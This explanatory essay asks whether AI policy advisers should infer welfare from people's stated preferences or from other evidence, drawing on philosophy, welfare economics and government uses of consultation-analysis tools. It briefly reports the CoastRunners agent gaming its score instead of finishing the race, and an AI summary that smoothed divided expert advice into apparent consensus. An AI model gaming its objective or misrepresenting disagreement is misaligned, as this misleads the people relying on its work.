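# Should AI systems infer human welfare from expressed preferences or from other measures of good?

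## What does it mean for an AI system to infer people's welfare?

Welfare, which philosophers and economists also call well-being, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Much of public policy is meant to improve it, so anyone who advises on policy, including an AI system, needs some way to tell what would make people better off. The system can rely on what people say would make them better off, what they choose, how their days feel to them, or whether they have such things as health and friends. These sources often agree, but inferring welfare becomes difficult when they don't.

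Suppose a city council asks an AI adviser whether to charge drivers to enter the city centre. Most residents surveyed by the council oppose the charge. The adviser also has hospital records, air-quality readings and travel data, which suggest that the charge would leave most residents better off, including many who oppose it, because they would breathe cleaner air and spend less time in traffic. Should the adviser recommend the charge?

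Deference, in this setting, means recommending what people say they prefer even where other evidence suggests that they would be better off with something else. Whether to defer depends on both what would be good for the residents and who is entitled to decide. These are separate questions, though easy to confuse. An adviser could be confident that the charge would improve most people's lives and still hold that a council has no right to impose it on a majority that objects.

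### Three accounts of welfare, and what counts as evidence of it

Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families. On the preference-satisfaction account, a person is better off when what they prefer happens. For example, a resident who wants the centre to stay free to enter is better off, other things equal, if it does, even if she never feels pleased about it.

On the experiential account, welfare consists in how a life feels to the person living it. Under hedonism, the best-known version, only pleasure and pain matter, so the charge helps a resident exactly to the extent that it makes her days more pleasant or less unpleasant.

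On the objective-list account, certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. Lists differ, but knowledge, friendship and health are common entries, and many lists also include pleasure. If health is on the list, healthier lungs would benefit even a resident who never thought about them.

Whether a figure measures welfare itself or is only evidence of it depends on the account of welfare. If welfare consists of a list of goods that includes health, a predicted fall in asthma attacks is itself a gain in welfare. On the experiential account, the fall causes gains, because people who can breathe feel better. On the preference-satisfaction account, it matters to the extent that residents want it. That account also treats the majority's "no" in the survey as close to a direct report of welfare. An adviser who thinks welfare is how life feels can still use the survey as a set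 of forecasts by people who know their own commutes. An adviser can therefore reject the preference-satisfaction account entirely and still consult preferences.

### Kinds of preference

"Preference" also has several meanings. A stated preference is one that a person reports in a survey, vote or consultation, while a revealed preference is one that an observer infers from the person's choices. The two can conflict in the same person. For example, a woman ticks "strongly oppose" on the council's form about a road charge, yet every morning she pays for a toll tunnel that saves her fifteen minutes. Her choice suggests that she values the time more than the money, and a charge that cleared the roads would offer her a similar trade. Her answer on the form isn't necessarily a mistake, though, because she may object to paying for a street that has always been free.

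A self-regarding preference concerns how one's own life goes, while an all-things-considered preference also takes in moral and social reasons. For example, a pensioner who doesn't drive and lives on a congested street might oppose a congestion charge, even though he would get cleaner air and pay nothing, because he thinks the charge would fall hardest on night cleaners who can't get to work by bus. His answer is sensible as a view about policy, but it wrongly suggests that the charge would make him worse off. A yes-or-no question doesn't separate the two kinds of preference, so an adviser that counts every no as "this would make me worse off" will miscount the people the charge would harm.

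An informed preference is what a person would prefer if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. An example is what residents would say about the charge once they had seen the journey-time forecasts and worked out how much they would pay in a year. An adaptive preference is one shaped by having few options. For example, people in a district that lost its buses a decade ago may have stopped wanting them back, and a survey there would then show little demand for a service that might help them a great deal.

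### Gabriel's six targets

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, writing at the AI company DeepMind, examines six candidates for what an AI system should serve, moving from each to the next by finding fault with it. He mostly considers one person with one AI system, which is a simpler case than a system serving a city.

He begins with instructions, where the system does what its user tells it to do. The problem is that the system can take instructions too literally. King Midas got exactly what he asked for. In the computer game CoastRunners, an agent trained to maximise its score went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. An adviser told to "cut congestion in the centre" could follow that instruction literally by closing the roads.

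That suggests a second target, the user's intentions, where the system does what the user meant. To do this, it has to understand a good deal about language, culture and institutions, which give words their implied meaning. Gabriel thinks researchers are right to work on this problem, but he doesn't think alignment can end there. People cannot supply a new intention for every decision a very fast system makes, and an intention may rest on a mistake or aim at harm.

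So the system might rely on people's revealed preferences instead of what they say, inferring what they want from their behaviour and helping them get it. The data are accessible, and welfare economists have studied the approach at length. Gabriel raises two practical objections. The first is what the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called degeneracy. Any observed behaviour would be optimal under many different goals, so a person's actual goal cannot be identified from the behaviour alone. A commuter who keeps driving after fuel prices rise might love driving, have no bus, or never have added up the cost. Ruling any of these out requires controversial assumptions about how rational people are. The second objection is that choices are informative only about situations people actually face, which leaves out emergencies and much else that is rare and important.

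Gabriel's deeper worry is that it isn't clear why people's choices should carry weight in deciding what an AI system ought to do. People choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction, or because they discount the future steeply. They also have preferences about how other people should behave, and a system that counts these automatically may restrict those people's freedom. Some of these preferences are malicious, such as when a resident backs the road charge mainly to spite the owners of large cars. Preferences also adapt to circumstances. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen on people whose hard lives have reconciled them to deprivation, and who may want less because they believe they can't hope for more.

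Informed preferences, the fourth target, partly address the first of those complaints. A system that asked what people would want if they were rational and well informed would avoid many errors of fact and reasoning. But it would have to filter the preferences it observes by a standard that doesn't come from observation. Some harmful preferences would also pass the filter, since, as Gabriel notes, drawing on David Hume, someone with full information who reasons faultlessly about means can still want to hurt himself or somebody else. Under a stricter standard of rationality, a person who gives up health and relationships to count blades of grass could be irrational however well he pursues that goal. But philosophers disagree about whether ends can be rational or irrational, and those who think they can disagree about which ends are rational.

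Gabriel therefore moves to interests, where the system does what is objectively best for the person. He expects less disagreement about this target, since most people accept some core elements of a good life, such as health, shelter, education, relationships and a sense of self-worth. A system with this target would not assist in self-harm, and it would be less likely to harm third parties. But the step is not fully neutral between theories of welfare. Someone who holds that welfare is the satisfaction of informed preferences will say that the fourth and fifth targets are the same, and Gabriel's examples of interests read much like an objective list.

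Even knowing what is in people's interests doesn't settle what to do. Stealing may benefit me, and punishing an innocent scapegoat might help a society avert violence, but that doesn't make either act right. Interests also leave open how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss, and whether future people or animals count. These gaps lead to the last target, values, under which the system does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. Gabriel prefers values partly because they can combine the other targets, letting people direct the system within limits that protect others. This still leaves the questions of which values to use and who chooses them. He replies that people hold different and reasonable moral views, so the task is to find principles they could fairly accept rather than to discover the true moral theory.

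### Tools that governments already use

Language models already routinely do part of the adviser's job. The UK's Incubator for AI, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), built a tool called Consult to analyse written responses to public consultations. *Consult* (2025), DSIT's public record of the tool, describes the steps. A language model labels each free-text answer as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal, lists topics, merges duplicates, rewords the topics neutrally and assigns them to individual answers. For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, the topics might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper". Civil servants can edit any of the model's output.

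In 2025 the AI tool Consult sorted responses to the Independent Water Commission, which was reviewing the regulation of water companies in England and Wales. The UK government reported in *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* that Consult sorted over 50,000 responses in around two hours for £240, with 22 hours of expert checking. It also reported that Consult agreed with one or both of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison favors Consult, because matching either of two groups is easier than matching one.

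A fairer measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the tool's themes that the reviewer also chose) with recall (the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If the tool assigns themes A and B to an answer and the reviewer assigns A, B and C, precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. On the water responses, Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other, so the tool still scored higher, but by a much smaller margin.

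This kind of accuracy doesn't show whose views the tool sorted. The Independent Water Commission (2025) counted 50,114 responses, of which 1,769 came directly through its online form, by email or by post. The other 48,345, about 96%, came through campaigns run by WildFish, Organise, 38 Degrees and Surfers Against Sewage. The campaigns were not improper, but even a perfect count of themes in these responses would not measure what water customers think.

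The UK's Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute developed a similar system, the Consultation Analysis Tool, and have used it on 200,000 responses. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) is more useful than most evaluations because it includes a blind test, in which the tool and human researchers worked without seeing each other's results. The tool found 124 of the researchers' 165 themes (75%), ranging from 57% to 85% across eleven questions. Half of the tool's themes matched none of the researchers' themes, and the evaluators did not establish whether the tool had made them up or the researchers had missed them or thought them minor. When the tool assigned the researchers' themes to individual answers, it scored an F1 of 0.75.

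In live use, where officials started from the tool's output and corrected it, the figures rose to 90% of themes and an F1 of 0.93. Some of the rise may come from different questions and newer models, and some from people's tendency to leave a plausible answer alone. A test of Consult on a benefits consultation has a related weakness, because the reviewers were editing Consult's own answers. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports that 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses, and that Consult's F1 against a single reviewer was 0.816, compared with 0.710 between two reviewers. But two people who separately edit the same draft will tend to differ more from each other than either does from the draft. The blind figures are a better guide to how well such tools do unaided.

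The Department for Transport also checked for bias on three questions and found no sign that the tool was systematically less accurate for particular demographic groups. However, its respondents came from an online panel, and only eleven were aged 70 or over. The department acknowledges that, however accurate the tool is, the frequency of a theme does not show what share of the public holds that view, because people choose whether to answer a consultation. In its internal guidance, it prefers wording such as "a dominant view was" to an exact percentage.

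The Canadian government used language models in a similar way but disclosed less about its method. In October 2025 ISED, the federal department for innovation and industry, asked the public what a new national AI strategy should include. *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (ISED, 2026) reports more than 64,600 responses to 26 questions from over 11,300 participants. ISED used four language models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to find common themes, had human reviewers validate the results, and called the outcome "thorough, unbiased reporting in record time". The Canadian technology news site BetaKit reported that ISED claimed a success rate of at least 90% in categorising responses, but that ISED did not disclose its prompts or how it had judged success (*Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*). BetaKit also ran its own keyword count and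 found a divided public (*We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*).

The sharpest criticism concerns a different part of the same exercise, in which ISED ran 32 reports from an expert task force through its models. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, Michael Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, compared the official summary with the reports and found that it had turned blunt advice into balanced priorities. Some experts wanted regulation quickly, and others warned that broad rules would slow deployment and hurt domestic firms, but the summary made trust and safety look like a settled objective. Geist's evidence is limited because he relied partly on his own AI summaries, from ChatGPT and Perplexity. His criticism also does not fully apply to the summary of the public's responses, where ISED did say that people were split between optimism and scepticism. Still, he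 describes a kind of error that theme-matching scores would not catch, because a summary can name every theme correctly and still omit that people disagree about what to do.

### From reporting opinions to recommending a policy

DSIT stresses that Consult "makes no decisions" and offers only a guide to the responses. Summaries and decisions are different, but less separate in practice than on paper. The UK government credited the tool with helping to speed up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. A second reader can check a summary's accuracy by going back to the responses, but the responses can't show in the same way that a recommendation is right.

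Suppose the council has a perfect summary of the responses to the road charge, and most respondents object, mainly because of the cost and the poor bus service. Before recommending that the council drop the charge, the adviser still has to decide how much the objections weigh against the health and travel data, how to count residents who never replied, and whether large gains for some make up for small losses to others. It also needs a reason why the objections matter, because that reason determines how new evidence should affect its advice. If the objections matter as a sign that residents would be worse off, good enough data on health and journey times can outweigh them. If they matter because being better off consists in getting what one prefers, the data are relevant only if they affect what residents want, or would want if they knew more. If they matter because the decision belongs to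 the residents, the adviser should show them the data and let them answer again.

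## Is welfare the satisfaction of preferences?

According to the simplest version of the preference-satisfaction account, one state of affairs is better for a person than another exactly when she actually prefers it, all things considered. She need not know that the preferred state has come about for it to be better for her.

The informed version of the preference-satisfaction theory defines a person's welfare by her informed preferences. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Roberto Fumagalli, 2025) distinguishes it from a more demanding "ideal" version, which uses what she would prefer if she had complete information and unlimited powers of reasoning. Both versions also require her preferences to be somewhat consistent. Someone who prefers the bus to the tram, the tram to cycling and cycling to the bus has no ranking that a policy could satisfy.

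Many philosophers write about desires, which have one object, rather than preferences, which compare two. Greaves and Lederman (2016) point out in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* that a theory which only counted satisfied desires would treat a new bicycle as equal to a good job. Preferences avoid this problem because a person can rank the job without the bicycle above the bicycle without the job. Most versions of these theories also ignore things people want only as a means to something else. If a skier wants snow only for a planned trip and then cancels the trip, the snow does her no good.

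### Why economists adopted it

Economists came to equate welfare with preference satisfaction through a problem of measurement. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, by Chris Heathwood, traces the change from A. C. Pigou, who in 1920 still believed that welfare consists of states of consciousness. To measure these states, Pigou proposed to put a money value on them indirectly, through people's desires and aversions. Later welfare economists dropped the states of consciousness and kept the preferences. In 1977 John Harsanyi wrote that the ultimate criterion of a person's good "can only be his own wants and his own preferences". Decision theory also contributed to this change, since F. P. Ramsey had stipulated in 1926 that he would call whatever a person ultimately desires a "good".

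This history explains why the account is popular but gives little reason to accept it. Pigou needed preferences to be a good enough measure of welfare, which is a weaker claim than that welfare consists in satisfying them.

### The main argument

The philosophical case runs roughly as follows.

1. Nothing is good in itself for a person unless it connects with what she would find attractive, at least if she were rational and aware of it.
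2. Only the satisfaction of her own preferences guarantees that connection.
3. So her welfare consists in the satisfaction of her preferences.

Peter Railton stated the first premise in 1986, and philosophers call it internalism about well-being. Heathwood suspects that most people who accept it do so because it simply seems right. It is hard to believe that we could benefit someone by giving her things she doesn't care about and never will. Many people find the premise compelling, but anyone who thinks that knowledge is good even for people who will never care about it has to reject internalism.

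The second premise is weaker. Enjoyment also engages the person who has it, and some philosophers think an experience is pleasant because the person having it wants to be having it. A mixed view, on which friendship benefits people only if they care about it, is also consistent with the first premise. Even if nothing could benefit a person without engaging her preferences, some of what she prefers might still not benefit her. People also seem to want things for themselves because those things are good for them, whereas on the preference account the things are good for them because they want them.

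Heathwood accordingly treats internalism as indirect support for the view that welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, and describes another way to argue for it. Getting what you want seems to be at least one thing that is good for you, so we can suppose that it is the only one and look for counterexamples. Friendship and knowledge don't immediately refute the view, because nearly everyone wants them. On this approach, the case for the view depends on how well it answers counterexamples.

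### Five hard cases

A thirsty hiker wants to drink from a river that, unknown to her, is polluted. The informed version deals with this easily, since she wouldn't want to drink if she knew. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, argues that a theory based on actual desires can deal with it as well. In the theory he defends, satisfying a desire adds its intensity to a person's welfare and frustrating it subtracts the same amount:

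$$W = \sum_{\text{satisfied}} \text{intensity} \; - \sum_{\text{frustrated}} \text{intensity}$$

Suppose the hiker's thirst has an intensity of 5, and falling ill would frustrate other desires (to walk, eat and sleep) with a total intensity of 30. Her total is 5 − 30 = −25 if she drinks and 30 − 5 = 25 if she doesn't. So, on the theory, drinking is good in itself but bad overall. To check that it is good in itself, Heathwood compares the two possible lives only up to the moment before the sickness starts. Over that period, the hiker who drank does seem better off.

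I think — and most readers will probably agree — 

that this reply succeeds. It has a consequence for policy, too. Even if actual preferences are what matter, getting the "no" she asked for may leave a resident worse off, so an adviser would still have to forecast what the charge does to everything else she wants. Heathwood also counts a desire only while it lasts. Someone whom a late-night advertisement talks into buying a gadget gains nothing if she no longer wants it when it arrives.

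Derek Parfit's case of the stranger is harder for the preference theory to answer. You meet a stranger on a train who seems to have a fatal disease, and you strongly want him to recover. You never meet again. Years later he recovers, and you never find out. It is hard to believe that his recovery made your life go better. Mark Overvold proposed counting only desires for things that can be true at a given time only if you exist at that time. This excludes your desire about the stranger, but it also excludes a football fan's desire for her team to win, which seems to matter to how her life goes. Heathwood suggests instead that a satisfied desire benefits you only if you are aware that it is satisfied, so the fan benefits when she sees the result. But then a spouse's affair does you no harm if you never learn of it and it affects nothing else in your experience. Some philosophers accept that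 the stranger's recovery benefits you. The case is still a serious objection to the unrestricted theory. Heathwood defends that theory against the other objections but says he thinks it is probably false because of this one.

Preferences about other people cause a second problem, which Overvold also raised. An act of self-sacrifice has to be voluntary, informed and against the agent's own interest. But if whatever a well-informed person most prefers is best for her, no voluntary and informed act can be against her interest, so self-sacrifice is impossible. Henry Sidgwick avoided this by counting only what people desire for themselves. That seems to exclude too much, since devoted parents sometimes benefit when their children thrive. Heathwood replies that a person's welfare depends on the sum of her satisfied desires. A mother who gives up her career to care for a sick son gets the outcome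 she most prefers, but it may satisfy fewer or weaker desires over her life than the alternative would have, so it can still be a sacrifice. This reply works for a theory that sums satisfied desires, but not for the view that the better outcome for a person is the one she ranks higher, which is closest to economists' practice.

Gabriel used John Rawls's example of a man who counts blades of grass to ask whether an aim can be irrational, but the example also tests what welfare is. The man has the talent to do many other things, but all he wants is to count grass, and more information might not change his mind. Heathwood accepts that the man is well off if he keeps getting what he wants. He thinks people who find the life a poor one are judging its excellence, which is different from welfare, and that we would probably harm the man by stopping him. He similarly argues that a terrorist who delights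 in children's suffering outrages us partly because the terrorist is doing well. Heathwood's reply is consistent, but it won't persuade someone who would feel sorry for the grass counter for his own sake. Heathwood can answer that we want more than welfare for the people we love, but then the two sides are disagreeing about what the word "welfare" covers.

Parfit's other case concerns addiction. He offers to inject you with a drug that will make you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and promises you a lifetime's supply. If welfare is the sum of satisfied desires, you should accept, but Parfit expected that few people would. One reply counts only desires that a person wants to have, but then animals, and people who never reflect on their desires, would have no welfare. Parfit preferred to count only desires about one's whole life or a large part of it, which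 some people also lack. Heathwood describes a more promising reply, which counts only what truly appeals to a person, not what she is merely disposed to go after. But behaviour alone often won't show which of the two lay behind a choice, so accepting this reply means losing some of the ease of measurement that attracted economists to the preference view.

### What better information repairs

The informed version of the theory corrects for mistakes of fact. Greaves and Lederman give the example of a man who prefers to leave home at 6 p.m. because he wrongly thinks he would otherwise miss his train. More information does little to resolve the cases of the stranger, the self-sacrificing mother or the grass counter, and relying on it raises further questions.

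Fumagalli says that the amount of information a person needs can reasonably vary with the person and the choice. That is sensible, but someone has to set the amount, and it can change what the person prefers. A resident who learns how much time the road charge would save might support it, and then oppose it on learning that it would divert traffic onto her own street. Requiring complete information doesn't help much either. If it includes knowing the true theory of welfare, we can no longer use the account to find out what that theory is.

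The standard of reasoning is just as hard to specify. Greaves and Lederman assume that it cannot include judgements such as "a life spent counting grass is worthless", because the account would then rely on some other theory of what is good. Requiring only consistency avoids this problem, but someone who consistently prefers to count grass would keep that preference, and the account would still treat satisfying it as good for him. Critics add that even the idea of "complete information" depends on value judgements. Fumagalli grants that working out someone's informed preferences usually takes assumptions about what welfare is, but he attributes this to the concept of welfare and not to the informed-preference account.

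A better-informed version of me might also not want what is good for me. James Griffin observed that he might love caviar if he fully appreciated it, but that giving him caviar now, with his untrained palate, would not benefit him. Railton's solution was to ask what the informed self would want for the actual, uninformed one. Heathwood points out that the informed self might feel only contempt for someone so ignorant, and wish him ill. Stipulating that the informed self is benevolent makes the theory circular, because it defines what is good for me as what someone who wants what is good for me would want me to have. Difficulties like these led Murphy (1999) to question the consensus among the account's defenders that it needs hypothetical desires.

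### Fumagalli's defence of the informed version

Fumagalli answers five objections. One, from Robert Sugden and other economists, is that the informed version assumes each of us has an "inner rational agent" whose consistent preferences everyday error hides. They argue that psychology gives no general reason to believe in such an agent, and that if informed preferences are merely hypothetical, they may reveal little about the actual person's welfare. Fumagalli replies that the conditions on information and consistency apply to preferences, whatever process produced them, so the view doesn't require an inner agent. He cites an approach by the economists Bernheim and Rangel, on which one option is clearly better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choice depends on how the options are presented, the approach doesn't rank them, unless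 she has demonstrably misunderstood them.

He also argues that satisfying well-informed and consistent preferences tends to leave people with more of what matters for their welfare. This supports the preference-satisfaction account less than it seems to, because if we can tell independently that satisfying such preferences tends to raise welfare, then welfare seems to be something separate that preferences track. The account requires that satisfying preferences is what welfare consists of.

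Another objection is that nobody can reliably work out a person's informed preferences. Someone who spends freely but wishes he saved more has conflicting preferences, and consistency alone doesn't show which one to set aside. Fumagalli answers that analysts can often rely on the choices that are consistent, and that a range may be good enough. If the most a person would pay for something varies between £20 and £30 with the wording of the question, the answer still lies between those figures. He concedes that this may fail where inconsistency is widespread, but thinks it rarely is.

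Philosophers such as Richard Kraut and Daniel Hausman raise the most important objection here. Even if we know exactly what a person would prefer with good information, why would her preferring it make it good for her? Fumagalli replies that defenders of the preference account needn't list everything that is good for people, and can count friendship as part of welfare as long as it counts because of informed preference. He adds that most cases are undisputed, because people usually prefer things that affect their own lives and usually know whether they got them, and that rival theories also face disputed cases. This shows that the preference account is no worse off than its rivals, but it doesn't explain why preferring something would make it good. We would expect the same agreement in ordinary cases if preferences were only evidence of welfare.

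The remaining objections are less serious. One is that economists and philosophers use "preference" for patterns of choice, mental attitudes and judgements. Fumagalli thinks that different uses can suit different purposes. Another is that preferences should be replaced with something more basic, such as fundamental desires or brain measurements. He replies that fundamental desires can be too vague to determine an answer, and that the same brain process can lead to choices with very different effects on welfare.

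Fumagalli concludes that philosophers and economists are justified in relying on the informed version, though he says it may not be the only plausible theory of welfare. His defence supports using informed preferences more convincingly than it supports the claim that welfare consists in satisfying them. He also concentrates on one person's welfare at a time, which a policy adviser can't do.

### Comparing one person with another

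Almost any policy helps some people at the expense of others. To judge whether it is worthwhile, an adviser has to compare these people's welfare, whether the aim is the greatest total, equality or helping the worst off. Greaves and Lederman distinguish two kinds of comparison. Comparing levels means judging whether Ana is better off in one situation than Ben is in another. Comparing units means judging whether Ana's gain from some change is larger than Ben's gain or loss. For example, someone who gives $5 for a mosquito net presumably loses far less than the child who sleeps under it can expect to gain.

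Preference orderings alone don't show how much one person would gain compared with another. Suppose the council can send a new night bus to only one of two districts. Ana and Ben each rank a bus to their own district first, a cycle lane second and no change third. Ana cleans offices and walks home for an hour at three in the morning. Ben would take the bus after the occasional concert. Their rankings are identical, but Ana would gain much more from the bus.

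Asking about gambles adds detail without solving the problem. Suppose that each of them is indifferent between the cycle lane for certain and a 50% chance of the bus with a 50% chance of no change. Decision theory can then give each of them a utility of 1 for the bus, 0.5 for the cycle lane and 0 for no change. Arguably these numbers compare the gaps within one person's ranking. But the scale is arbitrary, because for any positive number $a$ and any number $b$, the function

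$$u'(x) = a\,u(x) + b$$

represents the same preferences. Ana's utilities could just as well be 100, 50 and 0, and nothing in her preferences or Ben's tells us which scale to use.

Some economists try to avoid such comparisons by asking whether the winners from a policy could compensate the losers in money. Greaves and Lederman object that this in effect treats an extra dollar as worth the same amount of welfare to everyone, rich or poor. Counting survey answers has a similar flaw as a measure of welfare, since it gives Ana and Ben one vote each. There may be good reasons for equal votes, but they concern who is entitled to decide.

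Harsanyi proposed a way to use preferences to compare different people's welfare. Suppose Makena prefers meat and Laurence prefers fish. Each might also have a preference between being Makena, with her tastes, eating meat, and being Laurence, with his tastes, eating fish. Anyone who has such preferences, called extended preferences, already ranks one person's situation against another's. Greaves and Lederman think the idea makes sense because people can prefer things they know they can't have, as someone with an incurable illness prefers to be well.

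If everyone had the same extended preferences, the shared ranking would settle every comparison. Harsanyi thought they would, because differences in taste have causes, and we can include those causes in the description of each life. Greaves and Lederman, following John Broome, reply with the example of Olga, who values intellectual achievement, and Neil, who values high earnings. Even when the descriptions include these causes, Olga would rather be an academic with an academic's tastes and upbringing than a banker with a banker's, while Neil would rather be the banker.

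That disagreement can produce a contradiction. Take two situations, $w$ and $z$, and suppose that Ana and Ben each prefer $w$ for their own lives. Suppose also that everyone, including them, would rather be Ana in $z$ than Ben in $w$, and would rather be Ben in $z$ than Ana in $w$. A preference-satisfaction theory should respect people's preferences about their own lives, and it should respect unanimous preferences. Writing $(w, A)$ for being Ana in $w$, and $\succ$ for "is better than", we get

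$$(w,A) \succ (z,A) \succ (w,B) \succ (z,B) \succ (w,A)$$

so being Ana in $w$ is better than itself.

The obvious escape is to say that rational people must accept Ana's own ranking when they consider living Ana's life. Greaves and Lederman argue that every way of developing the theory from here has a serious cost:

- If "rational and informed" keeps its ordinary meaning, people needn't accept each other's rankings. Olga may think that even if she had a banker's tastes, it would be better for her to live as an academic and have those tastes frustrated. The theory then fails to respect people's preferences about their own lives.
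- If rational preferences must follow the facts about who is better off, but Olga and Neil may still disagree about whose life is better, then neither life is better. Across a whole country there will nearly always be someone who disagrees, so most comparisons between people disappear.
- If full information and rationality bring everyone to the same extended preferences, the comparisons return. But what is better for Ana now depends on what everyone else would prefer, and her idealised preferences may have little to do with what she actually values. The explanation also goes in a circle, since preferences are rational because they match what is better, and things are better because rational people prefer them.

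The argument counts against extended preferences, but Greaves and Lederman sketch two other options for the preference-satisfaction account. One is to compare people by the positions that outcomes occupy in their rankings. With only three outcomes, this gives the wrong answer about the night bus, since both Ana and Ben rank the bus two places above no change. A much longer list of outcomes might separate them, but the result would depend on what was on the list. The other option is to treat the strength of a preference as a basic fact that we can compare between people. This fits what most of us would say about Ana and Ben, but Greaves and Lederman note that philosophers have hardly explored it. For now, an adviser who wants to know whether Ana needs the bus more than Ben does will learn more from her hour's walk and how she feels at the end of it than from her ranking.

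## Can welfare be measured by how people feel?

Ana, the cleaner who walks home for an hour at three in the morning, could tell a researcher how she feels in at least three ways. She could rate the moment when her phone beeps during the walk. On Sunday she could say from memory how bad the week's walks were. Or she could answer a survey question from the UK's Office for National Statistics, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", on a scale from 0 to 10. People call all three answers "happiness", but they can differ. Ana might be cold and bored for most of each walk, remember mainly the minute when a car nearly hit her, and still give her life an 8 because her daughter has got into university.

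On an experiential account, only what Ana reports in her first answer is welfare itself. Her memory of a bad walk affects her welfare only because remembering can be unpleasant too. Life satisfaction is a judgement she makes by her own standards, and such a judgement can differ from how a person feels. An exhausted campaigner, for example, may judge her life a success while feeling wretched on most days. A hedonist can therefore treat Ana's 8 for life satisfaction as evidence of how she feels, but not as her welfare itself.

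Some social scientists treat life satisfaction as welfare itself. That view is closer to the preference-satisfaction account than to hedonism, because it measures a life against what the person wants from it. It implies that babies and dogs have no welfare, since they don't judge their lives as a whole. It also implies that someone who lowered her standards would be better off even if her mood and everything else in her life stayed the same.

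### Adding up moments

The best-known method for measuring experience over time comes from *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997). Jeremy Bentham used "utility" to mean pleasure and pain, while modern economists use it to mean the weight an outcome has in people's decisions. To show the difference, the paper describes a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between them. An economist who looked only at his choices would conclude that the toasters are equally good for him.

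Kahneman and colleagues start from instant utility, which is how good or bad a moment feels, with zero for a moment that is neither. They then propose three rules for the total. Adding a neutral stretch of time leaves the total unchanged. Improving a moment never lowers it. And replacing one stretch with another that has a higher total raises the total of the whole. They prove that these rules hold exactly when we rank experiences by

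$$U = \int_0^T v(u(t))\,dt$$

where $u(t)$ is instant utility at time $t$, $T$ is how long the experience lasts, and $v$ is a function that never falls as $u$ rises, with $v(0)=0$. The function $v$ is there because a person's ratings may only put moments in order, without showing how much better one is than another. If the differences between ratings are meaningful too, we can drop $v$ and simply add up the ratings.

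Suppose Ana rates every minute of her hour-long walk at −4, for a total of −240. A night bus would take 15 minutes, each of which she rates at −1, and she would sleep for the other 45 minutes, which we can count as 0. That totals −15, so the bus improves each night by 225.

The function $v$ matters when we compare short, intense discomfort with longer, milder discomfort. Ten minutes of freezing rain at −6 adds up to −60, and thirty minutes of drizzle at −3 adds up to −90, so the drizzle looks worse. But suppose a minute at −6 is really four times as bad as a minute at −3. If we set $v(-3)=-3$ and $v(-6)=-12$, the drizzle still adds up to −90, but the freezing rain adds up to −120 and is now worse. If Ana's ratings only rank moments, we can't use them to decide which calculation is right.

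The formula also ignores the order of events. A life that starts in misery and ends in joy has the same total as one that runs the other way. Kahneman and colleagues reply that each rating must already include the effects of earlier moments, such as dread, relief or boredom. This won't satisfy someone who thinks that an improving life is better even if its moments feel the same. *Back to Kahneman*, a later examination of the theory, says that using it requires ratings that capture everything relevant about each moment and an episode that is independent of others that might accompany it. It argues that such episodes may be hard to find. A short medical procedure probably comes close, but a night job that determines when a woman sees her children doesn't.

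### What patients remember

If people remembered experiences accurately, researchers could ask about them afterwards instead of prompting people by phone at the time. Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman tested this in a Toronto hospital with patients having a colonoscopy, an often painful bowel examination. Patients rated their discomfort every 60 seconds and later rated the total pain. Kahneman and colleagues report that the procedures lasted 23 minutes on average and varied a great deal, but the correlation between duration and remembered pain was only 0.03. The average of the pain at the worst moment and in the final moments had a correlation of 0.67 with remembered pain.

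This "peak-end" pattern can rank experiences differently from the sum of their pain. Suppose one patient's ratings, taken at equal intervals, are 2, 5, 8 and 7, and a second patient has the same four ratings followed by 4 and 2. The second patient's pain adds up to more (28 versus 22) but has a lower peak-end average (5 versus 7.5), so the second patient should remember the procedure as less bad.

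In a second study, the researchers randomly assigned half of 682 patients to have the instrument left in place for about a minute after the examination. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable, but for many patients it hurt less than the minutes before it. The patients assigned the extra minute remembered the whole procedure as significantly less unpleasant than the other patients did.

The same thing happens when people choose what to repeat. In another experiment, 32 people held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. They did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the experimenter slowly warmed the water to 15°C. When asked which trial to repeat, 69% chose the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. Most correctly identified which trial had lasted longer. People who compare two such trials on paper almost always choose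 the shorter.

These were brief episodes in which people sat or lay still and felt nothing pleasant, and Kahneman and colleagues warn that the exact pattern may not hold far beyond such cases. The results also don't show that memory is irrelevant to welfare. The study of 682 patients was partly meant to test whether people with better memories of the procedure would be more willing to return for another. If the extra minute persuades someone to come back, and a doctor then finds a cancer early, it may add far more good experience to her life than it took away.

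### The experience machine

Even a perfect record of feelings would measure welfare only if nothing else were good for people in itself. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked. You would seem to be writing a great novel or making friends while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. As an argument against hedonism, it goes like this:

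1. If only feelings mattered to welfare, a life in the machine that felt better than your real life would be better for you.
2. A life in the machine wouldn't be better for you just because it felt better.
3. So feelings aren't all that matters to welfare.

The first premise follows from hedonism, so hedonists usually attack the second. Most people say they wouldn't plug in, but they may have reasons that have nothing to do with their own welfare. They might worry that the machine would break down, or think they ought to stay and look after their children. They may also just prefer the life they know.

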